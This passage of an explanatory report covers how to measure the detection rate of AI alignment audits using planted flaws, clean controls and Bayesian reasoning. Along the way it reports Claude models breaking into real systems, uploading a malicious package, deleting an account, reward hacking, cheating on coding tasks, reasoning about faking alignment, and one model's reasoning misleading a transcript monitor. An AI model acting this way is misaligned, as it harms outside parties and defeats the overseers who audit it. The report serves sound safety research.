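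Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for such a link. They first examined 80 small models that another team had trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, and one gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. The naturalness of their reasoning had fallen to 47%, on a scale where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's.

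Retraining the models with DPO repaired much of this damage. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most. In 19 models from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also did better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models could therefore underestimate the logit lens's detection rate.

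The pattern did not hold for every flaw. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). These correlations do not establish that damage caused the differences, but they are a reason not to correct every detection rate by the same factor.

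The remedies for traces and damage can also conflict. Mixing in ordinary conversations is meant to hide the traces of narrow training, but it made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Those models had almost no detectable activation traces to begin with, so it brought no benefit there. Wang and colleagues prefer to blend the trained model's weights with the original's:

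$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The model keeps all of its new training at *q* = 1 and is the original model at *q* = 0. One model's age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but fell below the required level at *q* = 0.6. Blending towards the original restored most of the medical accuracy and natural reasoning that the model had lost.

### Whether a planted flaw can be known to be harder

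A planted flaw does not have to resemble a real one if it is harder to find. A test that catches the harder flaw should also catch the easier one, so its detection rate on planted flaws would be a cautious estimate of its rate on real ones. Arcadia Alignment accepts this argument for testing safety measures, and the models in AuditBench were trained to resist attempts to extract their secrets.

A flaw that is hard to detect with one test may be easy to detect with another. Training the AuditBench models not to confess did not stop them from reciting documents about their own behaviour. Some backdoors in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge evaded a standard detector but not a classifier that took the models' weights as input.

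Testers can sometimes establish which of two flaws is harder for a particular test to catch. Suppose a test covers 300 independent conversations and detects a flaw whenever it appears. If a planted flaw appears in 1% of conversations, the test has a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Any native flaw that appears more often in those conversations will be easier to catch. However, nobody knows how often an undiscovered flaw appears, or whether it would appear at all in the situations the test uses.

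Planting the same flaw by several independent methods helps expose a tool that depends on the traces of one method, because it will do badly on the others. This works less well if all the methods share a feature that native flaws lack. Six of the seven methods that Szablewski and colleagues used involve a separate round of training, and the tools often did worse on the seventh, which doesn't.

Training planted models in a way closer to normal development removes some of these shared features. The integrated method moves in this direction but changes only one late stage of training. Its developers expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. Arcadia Alignment wants to let flaws emerge from realistic training instead of teaching them directly.

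Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such experiment. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged *reward hacking*, or exploiting faults in how a task is scored. They then gave it a simplified simulation of a real attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, whereas none of the eight released models tested did. The drawback is that experimenters may not know in advance which flaws this kind of training will produce, and without knowing which flaws are present, they can't count how many a test misses.

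### Native flaws that audits met

The most direct way to check whether results on planted flaws carry over is to look at how audits handled flaws that nobody planted. The same assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises built by one outside supplier. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

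In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account.

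Anthropic attributes this behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. During the incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation and clearly recognised only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

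Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. The runs in the incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic is now adding tests with impossible tasks, several agents or thousands of steps.

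Earlier audits had found milder forms of both flaws. The reports Anthropic publishes with its models describe Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview using low-level access to running programs to search for login details. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had also compared a version trained on tasks that teach a model to respect limits with one trained without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

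After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with similar conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 82%, two runs have a 97% chance of including at least one such action. The original audit therefore probably missed the flaw because it lacked the right conditions, not because the flaw was rare or subtle under them. The 82% doesn't measure how often a new audit would detect the flaw, because the researchers already knew what to look for and their automated auditor actively tried to provoke the behaviour.

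Anthropic's earlier audit of a planted saboteur had failed for the same reason, so in this respect the planted flaw was a good guide to the native one. It was a poorer guide to how well monitoring would work. Monitoring had caught the saboteur, but when researchers used a monitor that reviews finished transcripts to check the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The same monitor would have caught the other two incidents the researchers tested, and newer monitors that can interrupt a run caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

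Checks during development also catch flaws that nobody planted. In some training tasks, a fault blocked the intended solution, and models guessed passwords or reset other people's accounts instead. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of these tasks, mostly as a result of its regular monitoring.

These cases can't be combined into a detection rate for flaws that weren't planted. A flaw that developers catch early may never reach a released model, and one they miss becomes known only if somebody notices its effects and discloses them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and that OpenAI did not disclose the incident until Reuters reported it.

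Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four known incidents, but overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. It found all four known incidents and no others as severe. The known incidents tested the search as planted flaws would, but catching four out of four is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53% (one-sided 95% bound). This bound also assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to recognise as the four Anthropic knew about when it designed the search.

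## Designing a planted-flaw test for AI audits

There are too few known incidents to calculate a detection rate for AI audits, so a developer who wants one has to plant flaws. Published exercises include workable methods for most steps of such a test, and some instructive mistakes.

### Stating the claim

The organisers should first write down the claim they want to support, or they may choose the most flattering interpretation once they have the results. "Our audit finds misaligned models" is too vague. A testable version would be "With 40 hours and access to the weights, our auditors flag at least 90% of models trained to underperform on hacking exercises, and at most 10% of clean models." This specifies the type of flaw, the auditors' resources and what counts as success. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors a written definition of sabotage that included examples, such as leaving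 out results, and excluded reasonable errors that did not change the main conclusion.

The claim should also specify how the organisers choose the flaws. In the sandbagging game, the red team chose both the flaws and the test tasks to defeat the blue team, which suits a claim about a malicious developer. For a claim about accidental flaws, the organisers should draw flaws from a list without regard to how hard they are to find.

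### How many flaws to plant

Catching 29 independent flaws without a miss supports a claim of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because an audit with a true rate of 90% would manage it only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). With 28 flaws, the figure is 5.2%, which is not quite enough. Organisers can allow for misses by planting more flaws:

| Misses allowed | Flaws needed | Chance that an audit with a true rate of 95% passes |
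|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The last column shows that a good audit will often fail the test, so organisers who expect a detection rate only slightly above 90% should plan to plant many more flaws. They also have to choose the number of allowed misses in advance. Suppose they plant 29 flaws and, if the audit misses exactly one, plant 17 more so that it can qualify under the second row. An audit with a true detection rate of 90% would then pass 7.2% of the time instead of 4.7%.

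The test needs 29 separate flaws for each class of flaw that the claim covers. AuditBench has 56 models but only four for each behaviour, and an audit that catches all four could still have a miss rate as high as 53%. By the same arithmetic, auditors must examine 29 independent clean controls without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

Auditing one flawed model 29 times is not a substitute for auditing 29 models with different flaws. An audit might always catch 70% of the flaws in a class and never catch the other 30%. If the organisers pick one flaw at random and repeat the audit 29 times, there is a 70% chance that it will catch the flaw every time. If they pick 29 different flaws at random, the chance that it will catch them all is about 1 in 31,000.

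Different flaws may also be too similar to count separately. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their 33 flaws are not independent, because one researcher planted them all. Two of the sabotaged projects were so alike that the team counted them as one attack in part of its analysis. Flaws are more independent when several people plant them, using several training methods and original models.

### Separating the teams

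The people who plant the flaws should not audit the models, because they already know the answers. They also should not judge the results, because they may be too generous or too strict with a partly correct report. In the hidden-objective game, Anthropic kept the red team, which planted the flaw, behind a strict information barrier, but that team also graded the reports.

Shenoy and colleagues had a neutral "gray team" choose the research questions, set the budgets and assess the auditors' answers. Taylor and colleagues used a referee, although a member of the red team drafted the rules. Their blue team had to disclose any accidental exposure to the red team's methods.

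A rehearsal can reveal whether information leaks from the red team to the blue team. Taylor and colleagues used their practice game partly to test how the red team handed over the models. In Anthropic's game, the red team meant to remove certain hidden tags from the training data but left them in 44 of about 70,000 examples. Even with so few left, one blue team used the tags in its investigation. Another team found the incriminating documents by searching the data for two invented people's names, which the AI that wrote the documents kept reusing.

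### Verifying that each flaw is present

If a planted flaw does not take hold, the audit will wrongly be counted as missing it, so someone must check every model after all its training, including any training to hide the flaw. Taylor and colleagues required the secret password to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 samples. The password could not contain hints for solving the task.

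For a flaw with a trigger, Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the behaviour on two sets of prompts that differ only in whether the trigger is present. This exposes a model that also misbehaves without the trigger. They also recommend checking that the model is otherwise normal. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four had measured general knowledge and none had fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

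### Clean controls

Clean controls should be trained as similarly as possible to the flawed models, but without the flaw. Otherwise, auditors can succeed by noticing which models have had extra training. For example, if the controls have had no extra training, a tool that flags any narrowly trained model will catch every flawed model in the test and raise no false alarms. But it will also flag a harmless production model that its developer has adapted for legal work.

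Training the clean control models can also introduce a flaw by accident. Taylor and colleagues required each clean model to score no more than five percentage points below its original version, because a larger drop could have meant that the model had learned to sandbag. Two clean models lost around ten points on the hacking exercises, so the organisers left those exercises out for both.

Even well-matched controls may not give the right false-alarm rate for production models. Treutlein and colleagues found that both of their clean controls misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. In the TrojAI competitions, organisers made the clean networks unusually robust, which probably made the flawed ones easier to pick out. A test can therefore use matched controls to check whether auditors can detect the flaw itself and ordinary production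 models to measure how often the audit would raise false alarms in use.

Organisers should choose the controls before anyone audits them, so that they cannot drop inconvenient ones. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) follows this rule in a study of whether coding models have memorised a public benchmark. Before seeing any model's answers, the researchers matched benchmark problems with similar ones from elsewhere.

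### What auditors and models know

Auditors should not know which models are flawed, and all the auditing games met this condition. Hiding the kind of flaw as well makes the test harder and usually more realistic. The blue team in the sandbagging game knew it was looking for sandbagging, so its results apply only to audits that look for sandbagging. Anthropic's teams did not know what kind of flaw their model had, but the instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours. The auditor who solved the game in 90 minutes did so by trying inputs based on that phrase.

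It is harder to hide from auditors that they are being tested. Evans and colleagues did this by secretly adding known cancers to a hospital's ordinary workload. An AI company could likewise add a planted model to its queue of routine audits. The auditors could agree beforehand to occasional unannounced tests, and the neutral team could keep a sealed record of the planted models so that nobody releases one by mistake. The auditors in the games run by Anthropic, Taylor and colleagues, and Shenoy and colleagues knew they were in an exercise and may have been more suspicious than usual.

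Auditors who know they are being tested also need to know how common flaws are, or each will guess differently. Shenoy and colleagues told theirs that every record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, independently of the others, so an auditor who had just seen three sabotaged records had no reason to expect a clean one next. But people tend to miss more flaws when flaws are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so a detection rate measured at 50% prevalence will probably be too high for routine work. Lowering the prevalence to 5% would mean hiding 29 flawed records in a set of 580. At 90 minutes per record, the audits would take 870 hours instead of 87. Unannounced tests avoid most of this extra work.

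An auditor who knows about the test may work harder. The audited model may also recognise the test and hide its flaw. Organisers can't measure this second risk with most planted flaws, because those flaws appear whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. To measure it, they can include some flaws that disappear when a prompt looks artificial.

Some researchers try to make simulated tasks more realistic by giving the auditing agent a real codebase to draw on. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects reward-hacking scores in the automated auditor Petri. The average score on a ten-point scale fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The targets may have behaved better in a more realistic setting, or the codebase may have limited the scenarios the auditor could invent.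 Either way, a detection rate measured without the codebase may not apply to audits that use it.

### Keeping flaws unseen

Developers of auditing tools will tune them, perhaps unintentionally, to the flaws they practise on, as happened with fuzzers and LAVA-M. Organisers should therefore set aside whole classes of flaw, because setting aside some models is not enough if those models have the same kinds of flaw as the practice models. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models with 6 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. Their overall success rates include those six, so the results for the other eight better indicate how the tools handle unfamiliar flaws.

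Shenoy and colleagues developed the prompts for their AI auditors on four of the ten research projects. They then repeated the comparison with human auditors on the other six and reached broadly the same result.

Organisers should also retire each flaw once auditors have learned what it was. Shenoy and colleagues never gave anyone two records from the same project, because they revealed the truth after each audit. Retired flaws are still useful for training auditors and developing tools.

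### Fixing the rules and checking the judge

The organisers should settle the time limit, tools, instructions and scoring before the first audit. Small changes in an automated auditor's instructions can have large effects. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor Petri records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pairing. A short summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of the same increase. They recommend careful pilot runs, and the organisers should keep these separate from the final results.

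The rules should also cover unexpected events. In Anthropic's game, one researcher in New York found the decisive documents before most of the team in California was awake, so the organisers split the team in two to let the others continue. Shenoy and colleagues changed their procedure after 11 of 104 audits, but they also reported the result without those 11, and the AUROC was almost identical (0.583 instead of 0.588).

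The test also needs a rule for scoring audits that break down. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditing agent wrote its commands as ordinary text, so no audit took place and the run received the lowest score. Elsewhere in the experiment, a provider's safety filter blocked one of the auditor models. Such failures should count as misses if the claim is about what an audit catches in practice.

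Someone must then decide whether each report describes the planted flaw, and errors in these decisions distort the detection rate. If a judge accepts only 90% of correct reports, even a perfect audit has a 4.7% chance of getting credit for all 29 flaws. A judge who accepts vague reports makes the audit look better than it is. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three AI judges, after the judge they first chose refused to score too many transcripts. The three agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

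Judges who agree can still be wrong, since they may all make the same mistake. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, two researchers independently checked a sample of the automatic scorer's decisions without knowing which answers came from the benchmark and which from the controls. They did know how the scorer had grouped the answers, and it would be safer to hide this too. Organisers can also measure a judge's error rates by planting reports they know to be right or wrong among the real ones.

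### Costs and objections

Such a test takes a lot of labor. In the main sandbagging game, the blue team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, testing 29 flawed models and 29 clean ones would take about 2,800 person-hours for a single flaw class. Taylor and colleagues also say that the work is hard to divide among teams and that every team has to meet the same deadlines. They see games with people as a way to discover how methods fail, and suggest that automated auditors may eventually provide the quantitative results. A company can also make a weaker claim that requires fewer flaws, since catching five out of five is enough to show a detection rate above 50%.

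Published flaws, like AuditBench's public list of behaviours, may end up in the training data of future AI auditors. Shenoy and colleagues used new research projects partly because models may have already learned the correct results of published ones. Their records are now public too, which makes them less suitable for testing future models. Organisers can publish retired flaws and keep the current ones private, but outsiders must then trust results that they cannot yet reproduce. Giving an independent team access to the private flaws would reduce that problem.

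Releasing deliberately flawed models is risky because someone could deploy one by mistake or use the published training method to build a worse one. Many of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, are mild, but one of its models writes exploitable faults into code for training other AI systems. Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless released their models, data and tools so that others could test and improve auditing methods, and several later studies relied on them. Organisers can often replace a dangerous behaviour with a harmless one, as Szablewski and colleagues did with cakes and submarines, but they then need evidence that the two are equally hard to detect. If the test requires a dangerous flaw, organisers can let outside auditors examine the model on the organisers' computers without releasing its weights.

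## What a clean audit licenses when the detection rate is known

Once a developer has measured how often its audit catches planted flaws, it can calculate how likely a model is to be flawed when the audit finds nothing. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a certain flaw, and an audit catches 80% of these and raises no false alarms. The audit passes all 900 sound models and 20 flawed ones. Of the 920 models that pass, 2.2% are flawed, compared with 10% before the audit.

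In general, let *p* be the *prior probability*, the probability of a flaw before the audit. A flawed model passes with probability 1 − *d* and a sound one with probability 1 − *f*. Dividing the share of models that are flawed and pass by the share that pass gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If the audit caught only 22% of flaws, about the rate the AuditBench agent achieved on its hardest group of models, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of a flaw only to 8.0%. False alarms also weaken a clean result. The auditors of sabotaged research projects flagged 55% of the sabotaged records and 35% of the honest ones. At those rates, the probability that a record is sabotaged falls from 10% to 7.1% when they don't flag it.

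### The prior probability

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of none:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

A planting experiment measures the fraction on the right, which is how much a clean audit lowers the odds. It cannot supply the odds before the audit, because the organisers decided how many flawed models to include. The table shows how much the answer depends on them when there are no false alarms:

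| Probability of a flaw before the audit | After a clean audit, *d* = 80% | After a clean audit, *d* = 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 43.8% |

A developer might estimate *p* from its earlier models, but it has few of them. Twenty sound models in a row would still be compatible with a process that produces a flawed model 13.9% of the time. The developer would also have to know that those models were sound, but often it knows only that they passed similar audits.

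### Few planted flaws and repeated audits

Anthropic's exercise with overt saboteurs caught three out of three, which at one-sided 95% confidence shows only that *d* is above 37%.

Using the whole range of possible detection rates in Bayes' rule requires a probability for each. It is common to start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. If the audit then catches all three planted flaws, the expected rate is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. A single clean audit would lower a 10% prior to 2.2%, just as it would if the rate were known to be exactly 80%.

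It does make a difference when the developer runs the audit twice. If *d* were known to be 80%, two independent audits would both miss a flaw 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With only three catches to go on, the miss rate *m* = 1 − *d* has the probability density 4(1 − *m*)³, and the chance that both audits miss is

$$\int_0^1 m^2 \cdot 4(1-m)^3 \, dm = \frac{1}{15} \approx 6.7\%$$

The chance is higher because both audits have the same unknown detection rate. If the first audit misses a flaw, the rate is probably lower than 80%, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from one in five to one in three.

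### Flaws that every audit misses

Repeating a clean audit may not provide more evidence, even when the developer knows the detection rate exactly. If an audit with an 80% detection rate always catches the same 80% of flaws and always misses the rest, the probability of a flaw stays at 2.2% from the first clean audit to the hundredth. Having new auditors re-audit some of the models with planted flaws would show whether they miss the same flaws as the first auditors.

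Most real cases lie between this and full independence. If two audits have the same detection rate and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss is

$$(1-d)^2 + \rho\, d(1-d)$$

With *d* = 80% and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both audits miss a flaw is 12%, and two clean audits reduce a 10% prior to 1.3%, compared with 0.4% if misses were independent. Auditors' misses will usually be less correlated if they use different evidence and tools.

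Some flaws may belong to classes that nobody thought to plant. Let *u* be the share of the prior probability that lies in classes for which the detection rate is zero. However many audits the model passes, the probability of a flaw cannot fall below

$$\frac{pu}{pu + 1 - p}$$

If *p* is 10% and *u* is 20%, this floor is 2.2%. If *u* is 50%, it is 5.3%. The next table starts from a 10% prior and compares three audits that each have an expected detection rate of 80% on the flaws that the developer planted:

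| Clean audits | *d* known, misses independent | *d* estimated from three catches in three | *d* known, but 20% of possible flaws undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.09% | 2.2% |

The last column barely improves after the second audit. A developer in that position would gain more from finding a new way to test than from a sixth audit. The share *u* is a matter of judgement, but zero is hard to defend after Claude models broke into real systems under conditions that Anthropic's audits had never included.

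### Imperfect transfer and rare flaws

The detection rate in the formula is the rate for native flaws, which may be lower than the rate measured on planted ones. In the study that planted the same quirks in seven ways, one tool identified quirks planted by the most natural method only about a quarter as often as its average across all methods. If an audit that detects 80% of planted flaws had the same proportional drop on native flaws, it would detect 20% of them, and a clean result would lower a 10% prior only to 8.2%.

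A developer who doesn't know whether the detection rate for planted flaws carries over to real ones can average the two cases. If the full 80% and the reduced 20% are equally likely, one clean audit leaves a 5.3% chance of a flaw, and two leave 3.6%. Two would leave 0.4% if the rate definitely carried over. Better evidence on whether it does could therefore be worth more than a second audit.

Rarity also causes trouble, because it lowers the share of alarms that are correct. By the same reasoning as before, this share is

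$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 47% of alarms are correct when one model in ten is flawed, but only 7.5% are when one in a hundred is. People who review these alarms soon learn that most are false. An audit usually counts as clean if the reviewers have dismissed every alarm, so the effective detection rate is the chance that the audit flags a flawed model *and* the reviewers believe the alarm. If they correctly dismiss all the false alarms but also dismiss half of the true ones, the effective detection rate is 40%, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw from 1% to 0.6% instead of to 0.2%.

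### How vets certify freedom from disease

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they must show that a country is free of a disease without testing every animal. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) gives a method for calculating the probability that a country is disease-free when surveillance has found no cases.

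The method starts with a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection that the surveillance is supposed to detect. Suppose this is 1% of animals, and a test detects 90% of infected ones. Each randomly chosen animal then has a 0.9% chance of testing positive if the disease is present at that level. For 300 animals, the chance of at least one positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.9)^{300} = 93\%$$

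This is the sensitivity of the whole survey, and it replaces *d* in Bayes' rule. The false-alarm rate is zero because vets investigate each positive result until they confirm or rule out infection. When some herds are more likely to be infected or tested than others, analysts use a *scenario tree* to divide the animals into groups and calculate the chance of detection in each.

Evidence from past years also counts, but it loses value because the disease could have arrived since. If *i* is the probability of a new introduction and *q* is the probability of infection after last year's clean survey, this year's prior is

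$$p = q + i - qi$$

Suppose the yearly survey has a sensitivity of 80%, infection has a 2% chance of entering the country each year, and the initial probability that the country is infected is 50%. That probability falls to 17% after one clean year and 4.3% after two, but with more clean years it levels off at about 0.5%. Without new introductions, it would keep falling towards zero.

An AI developer could use the same structure by stating how likely its audit was to detect a flaw that appeared in at least 1 in 1,000 conversations of a given kind, instead of stating generally that the audit found no misalignment. Each new round of training would count as a possible introduction of a flaw, so evidence from an earlier version would help but could never lower the probability of a flaw to zero. Vets have a large advantage over AI developers because they can measure a test's sensitivity on naturally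 infected animals, so they don't have to assume that planted cases resemble natural ones.

### Arguing from a partly specified prior

Few people could defend an exact prior for how a flaw might behave. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the part of the prior that they can justify, then calculates the worst answer compatible with that part. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the approach for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others later extended it, partly for self-driving cars.

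Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model lacks a certain flaw, but has no opinion about how often the flaw would show itself if present. The model then behaves well in 1,000 independent conversations. If the flaw appears in a share *q* of conversations, the probability that it appears in the next one is

$$\frac{0.1 \, q(1-q)^{1000}}{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^{1000}}$$

Misbehaviour is unlikely in the next conversation if *q* is very small, and would almost certainly have shown up already if *q* were large. The whole expression is largest when *q* is about 1 in 1,000, where it comes to about 1 in 25,000. The assessor can claim this bound without choosing a value for *q*.

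The same evidence does not lower the worst-case probability that the flaw exists, which stays at 10% because the flaw might appear only once in a billion conversations. How much this matters depends on how much people use the model. The worst-case chance that the flaw appears at least once is 2.6% over the next 1,000 conversations, but 9.9% over the next million, almost as high as if there had been no test. All these figures assume that future conversations resemble the tested ones, so they don't cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

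The method also works when the detection rate is uncertain. If a developer is 90% confident that *d* is at least 80% and can't justify any claim about the remaining 10%, the worst case is that *d* is zero there. One clean audit then reduces a 10% prior probability of a flaw to 3.0%, and no number of clean audits can reduce it below 1.1%.

### How Anthropic argues from clean audits

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging organisations that use it. It rates the risk "very low but not negligible". It doesn't use Bayes' rule, but its four main claims correspond closely to the parts of such a calculation:

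| Anthropic's claim | Part of the calculation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently | Prior, *p* | Experience with earlier models, training incentives |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | The clean result | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Detection rate, *d* | Exercises with planted flaws, tests of covert abilities |
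| The model can't easily reason in secret or carry out long plans | Chance that sabotage succeeds | Ability tests, a staff survey |

Nobody has put a number on the prior probability that the model has a dangerous goal. One piece of evidence is a scan in which Claude Opus 4.5 read the code of Anthropic's training tasks and scored how strongly each might encourage a model to seek power. No task it managed to score got more than 18 out of 100. But Anthropic made up the scale for this purpose, and nobody has shown how the scores relate to the probability of a dangerous goal.

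Anthropic also argues that earlier models were so widely used that warning signs would probably have appeared if they had dangerous goals. This is another argument from a clean audit, with ordinary use as the test, and the chance that ordinary use would have revealed such goals hasn't been measured either. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for months. If earlier models could do that, the low prior and the clean assessment would both be wrong for the same reason.

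The detection rate is the best-measured quantity. Anthropic concludes from its exercises that its methods "catch at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied", at least in weaker models. The automated audit found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but Anthropic had produced these by instructing the model rather than training it. One of the three misses was a model that quietly underperformed at research, which is relevant to the sabotage the report considers. The exact 95% confidence interval for a detection rate based on 7 out of 10 is 35% to 93%. With no false alarms and an illustrative prior of 10%, a clean result would therefore leave a probability of between 0.8% and 6.7% that the model has the flaw.

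Opus 4.6 was more capable than any model in these exercises, and Anthropic had not fully repeated them with its newest tools or models. Anthropic expects its current methods to be substantially better than the ones it tested, but a more capable model may also be better at hiding its flaws, and the exercises can't show which improvement is larger.

In another test, the model had to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when monitors could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". This holds for a model that has to act many times, since three independent attempts would all succeed only 0.6% of the time. A model that needed to act only once would still have an 18% chance of success. The other 82% may include attempts that failed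 without anyone noticing them, so it is not quite a detection rate.

Anthropic allows for the risk that remains because some classes of flaw were never planted. It has "high but not perfect confidence" that the model does not consistently pursue dangerous goals, but assumes that the model may have rare, undiscovered forms of misbehaviour that appear only in particular situations. It expects deliberately inserted backdoors to be especially hard to catch, and for these it relies on monitoring and on the model's limited abilities.

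How well monitoring works depends on its coverage. Anthropic's automatic monitor checked at least 10% of prompts from most employees who used its coding tool. Even if it flagged every act of sabotage by the model in the prompts it checked, a monitor with 10% coverage would catch a single act only 10% of the time. If the acts were independent, it would take 22 of them for the chance of catching at least one to reach 90%.

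### METR's doubts about the detection rate

The evaluation organisation METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall rating, but its main disagreement concerns "the sensitivity of the alignment assessment". It marks the first, second and fourth claims "Agree" or "Mostly agree", and the third, that the model cannot hide its goals, "Uncertain".

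One reason is that models can often recognise artificial tests. Anthropic reduced this problem by making its scenarios more realistic and by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, but METR wanted a deeper analysis of how often the model noticed and what difference it made. Bayes' rule requires the detection rate for a model that really has dangerous goals. Such a model has more reason than a harmless one to behave well when it suspects a test, so measuring the effect on harmless models could understate the problem.

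METR also found native flaws. Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long programming tasks, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, though METR says the comparison isn't rigorous. In two of 250 trials run by another group, the model reasoned openly about pretending to share its trainers' aims. METR takes such behaviour as a sign that the assessment may have missed other problems. METR didn't have two inspectors' lists to compare, so its findings don't give a detection rate.

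The doubt matters most where Anthropic relies on the assessment. Anthropic lists eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and in three of them it treats the model's lack of harmful tendencies as a strong protection. These are broad underperformance in safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, and manipulation of government decisions. In the first and third, it rates monitoring and related safeguards as only weak protection. METR considers Anthropic's case weakened for exactly these three because it depends on the assessment.

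The fourth claim rests partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that five of them first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. Someone measuring a planted-flaw test fairly would not ask only the auditors with inconvenient answers to reconsider.

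METR (2026) reviewed a revised version of the report and kept its main disagreement about sensitivity. It had agreed with the overall conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A record of use is valuable because it covers situations that the audit never created, but it includes only the incidents that someone noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest of the company's 2026 hacking incidents went undetected for about three months. If incidents can go undetected for that long, a few weeks without a known incident are weak evidence that none occurred.

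One limit of METR's review is that Anthropic could veto its publication. The only changes Anthropic required concerned confidential details of the model's training, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions without a general veto.

### Passing the audit and evading the monitors

In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. It describes the sources of evidence for these two chances as "often independent". If they were fully independent, Anthropic could multiply the two probabilities.

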